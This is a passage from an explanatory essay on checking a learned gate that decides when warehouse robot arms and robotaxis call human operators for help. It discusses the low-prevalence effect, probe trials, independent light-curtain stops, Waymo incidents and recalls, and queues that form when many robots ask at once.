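During a period of full supervision, a person watches everything and takes over when necessary, while the gate runs silently in the background. Engineers can then compare the gate's decisions with the person's takeovers, using measures such as IOU and DCI or by listing the takeovers the gate missed. Supervising one shift a week would take a fifth of an operator's working week. The shift has to vary, because supervising only Monday mornings would miss a hazard that occurs only during night deliveries.

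People also miss rare events. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets, such as weapons in luggage. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say no target was present, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Earlier studies it cites found that rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. Professionals showed the same tendency as novices. The combined figure may overstate the effect, since smaller studies reported larger effects.

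The tendency was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. An operator who answers fifty calls and finds nothing wrong each time gets similar feedback, and may be quicker to dismiss the next one. This is a reason to limit needless calls even when the operator has time for them.

Planted test cases can help people notice rare events. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary images. Adding 50 planted images with a T to 250 ordinary ones, and pointing out the T after each answer, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. When there were two possible targets, the improvement for each depended on how often it appeared among the planted images. Airport scanners already use this method, adding false images of weapons to pictures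 of real bags. A warehouse could insert clips of a dummy hand into the operator's video, which should help the operator notice real hands but probably not a leaking battery.

Incident reports from people outside the system don't depend on the gate or the operator. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its driverless cars after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described a later case in Austin on January 12, 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and correctly asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, without a crash, while the bus's stop arms were still out.

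In a log, that exchange would look like a needless request for help, and a gate trained on it would learn to ask less often about school buses. The school district's reports to the investigators included the incident. In a warehouse, the worker who pulled a hand away in time is often the only person who knows that the arm failed to stop, so reporting has to be quick and carry no penalty. But these reports come after the danger and cover only what people notice. Calculating a rate from them also requires a count of how often the robot worked safely or asked for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven self-driving companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles.

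New kinds of danger keep appearing even after years of use. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. When the warehouse finds a new kind of danger, it should add that kind to the list and repeat the test with it left out, before using the new records for training.

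### Stops that do not depend on the gate

The main protection for a hand in the carton should be a fixed stop, such as a light curtain. This is a row of beams across an opening that cuts power to the motors when anything breaks a beam. It doesn't need to recognise a hand, and retraining doesn't change when it acts. If a hand can move at 2 metres per second and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the beams have to be at least 0.6 metres from the nearest point the gripper can reach.

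The curtain also stops the arm when a worker only wants to straighten a label. Forty such stops a day, at 30 seconds each, take 20 minutes away from packing. The curtain protects only against dangers that someone foresaw, so it would do nothing about a leaking battery. Its sensors and wiring should be separate from the gate's, so that one dirty lens or software fault can't disable both.

A fixed stop also produces useful records. Each time something breaks the curtain's beams and the gate has not called for help, engineers have a possible missed ask, found independently of the gate. They should review these cases even though the curtain prevented an injury, because otherwise they won't see how badly the gate performs when hands are in the way.

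Stopping is harder on a road. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their vehicles pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. The office points out that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. Pulling over also depends on the same driving system that asked for help, so it protects against a missing answer but not every failure of that system.

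### When many robots ask at once

Robots that run the same gate can all call for help at once, but staffing plans often assume that they need help at different times. Suppose one operator serves 30 packing arms, each arm calls once an hour, and each call takes a minute. The operator is busy half the time, and most calls get a quick answer. If a supplier then changes the cartons and all 30 arms call within the same minute, the last arm waits 29 minutes.

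This happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the Saturday of the power cut. Requests for confirmation surged and formed a backlog, and the slow responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

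Nothing Waymo has published shows that it learned this asking rule from takeovers. It describes the confirmation checks as protocols it established out of caution during its early deployment, which sounds more like a rule engineers wrote. The power cut is therefore evidence about what happens when many robots share an asking rule, but not about how reliable gates trained on takeover records are. A learned gate could cause the same surge if every copy treats dark traffic lights as unfamiliar.

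Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months later, reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough on a normal day. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, agents usually respond within seconds, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Many requests are therefore unnecessary in hindsight, but they may still lengthen the queue when many cars ask at once.

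Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This reduces unnecessary requests for help, but it also removes a human check at junctions where something else may be wrong. An operator could also answer once for a whole group of robots, which is fast but spreads any mistake to all of them. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can offer fewer rides, bring in more staff or pass requests to another centre.

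Extra staff may not be enough if the robots block each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some of the stranded Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately cannot work out that order. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), however, remote operators guiding vehicles past road works could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one.

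Some requests are predictable, and a robot can avoid making them when staff are busy. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) used 33,079 recorded transport requests from a university hospital to simulate delivery robots that need people to load and unload them. When the dispatcher chose robot trips to keep deliveries on time, 46% of those trips began while every human transporter was busy. A rule that sent a robot only when someone was free to help halved the calls to staff and reduced delays, mostly by using the robots less. The packing arm could leave awkward cartons until an operator is free, but it can't postpone a call about a hand.

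Before approving the gate, the manager can test for a surge of help requests by putting the same unfamiliar carton in front of every arm within a minute and timing how long the last arm waits for an answer. Every arm has to be able to stay safe for that long.
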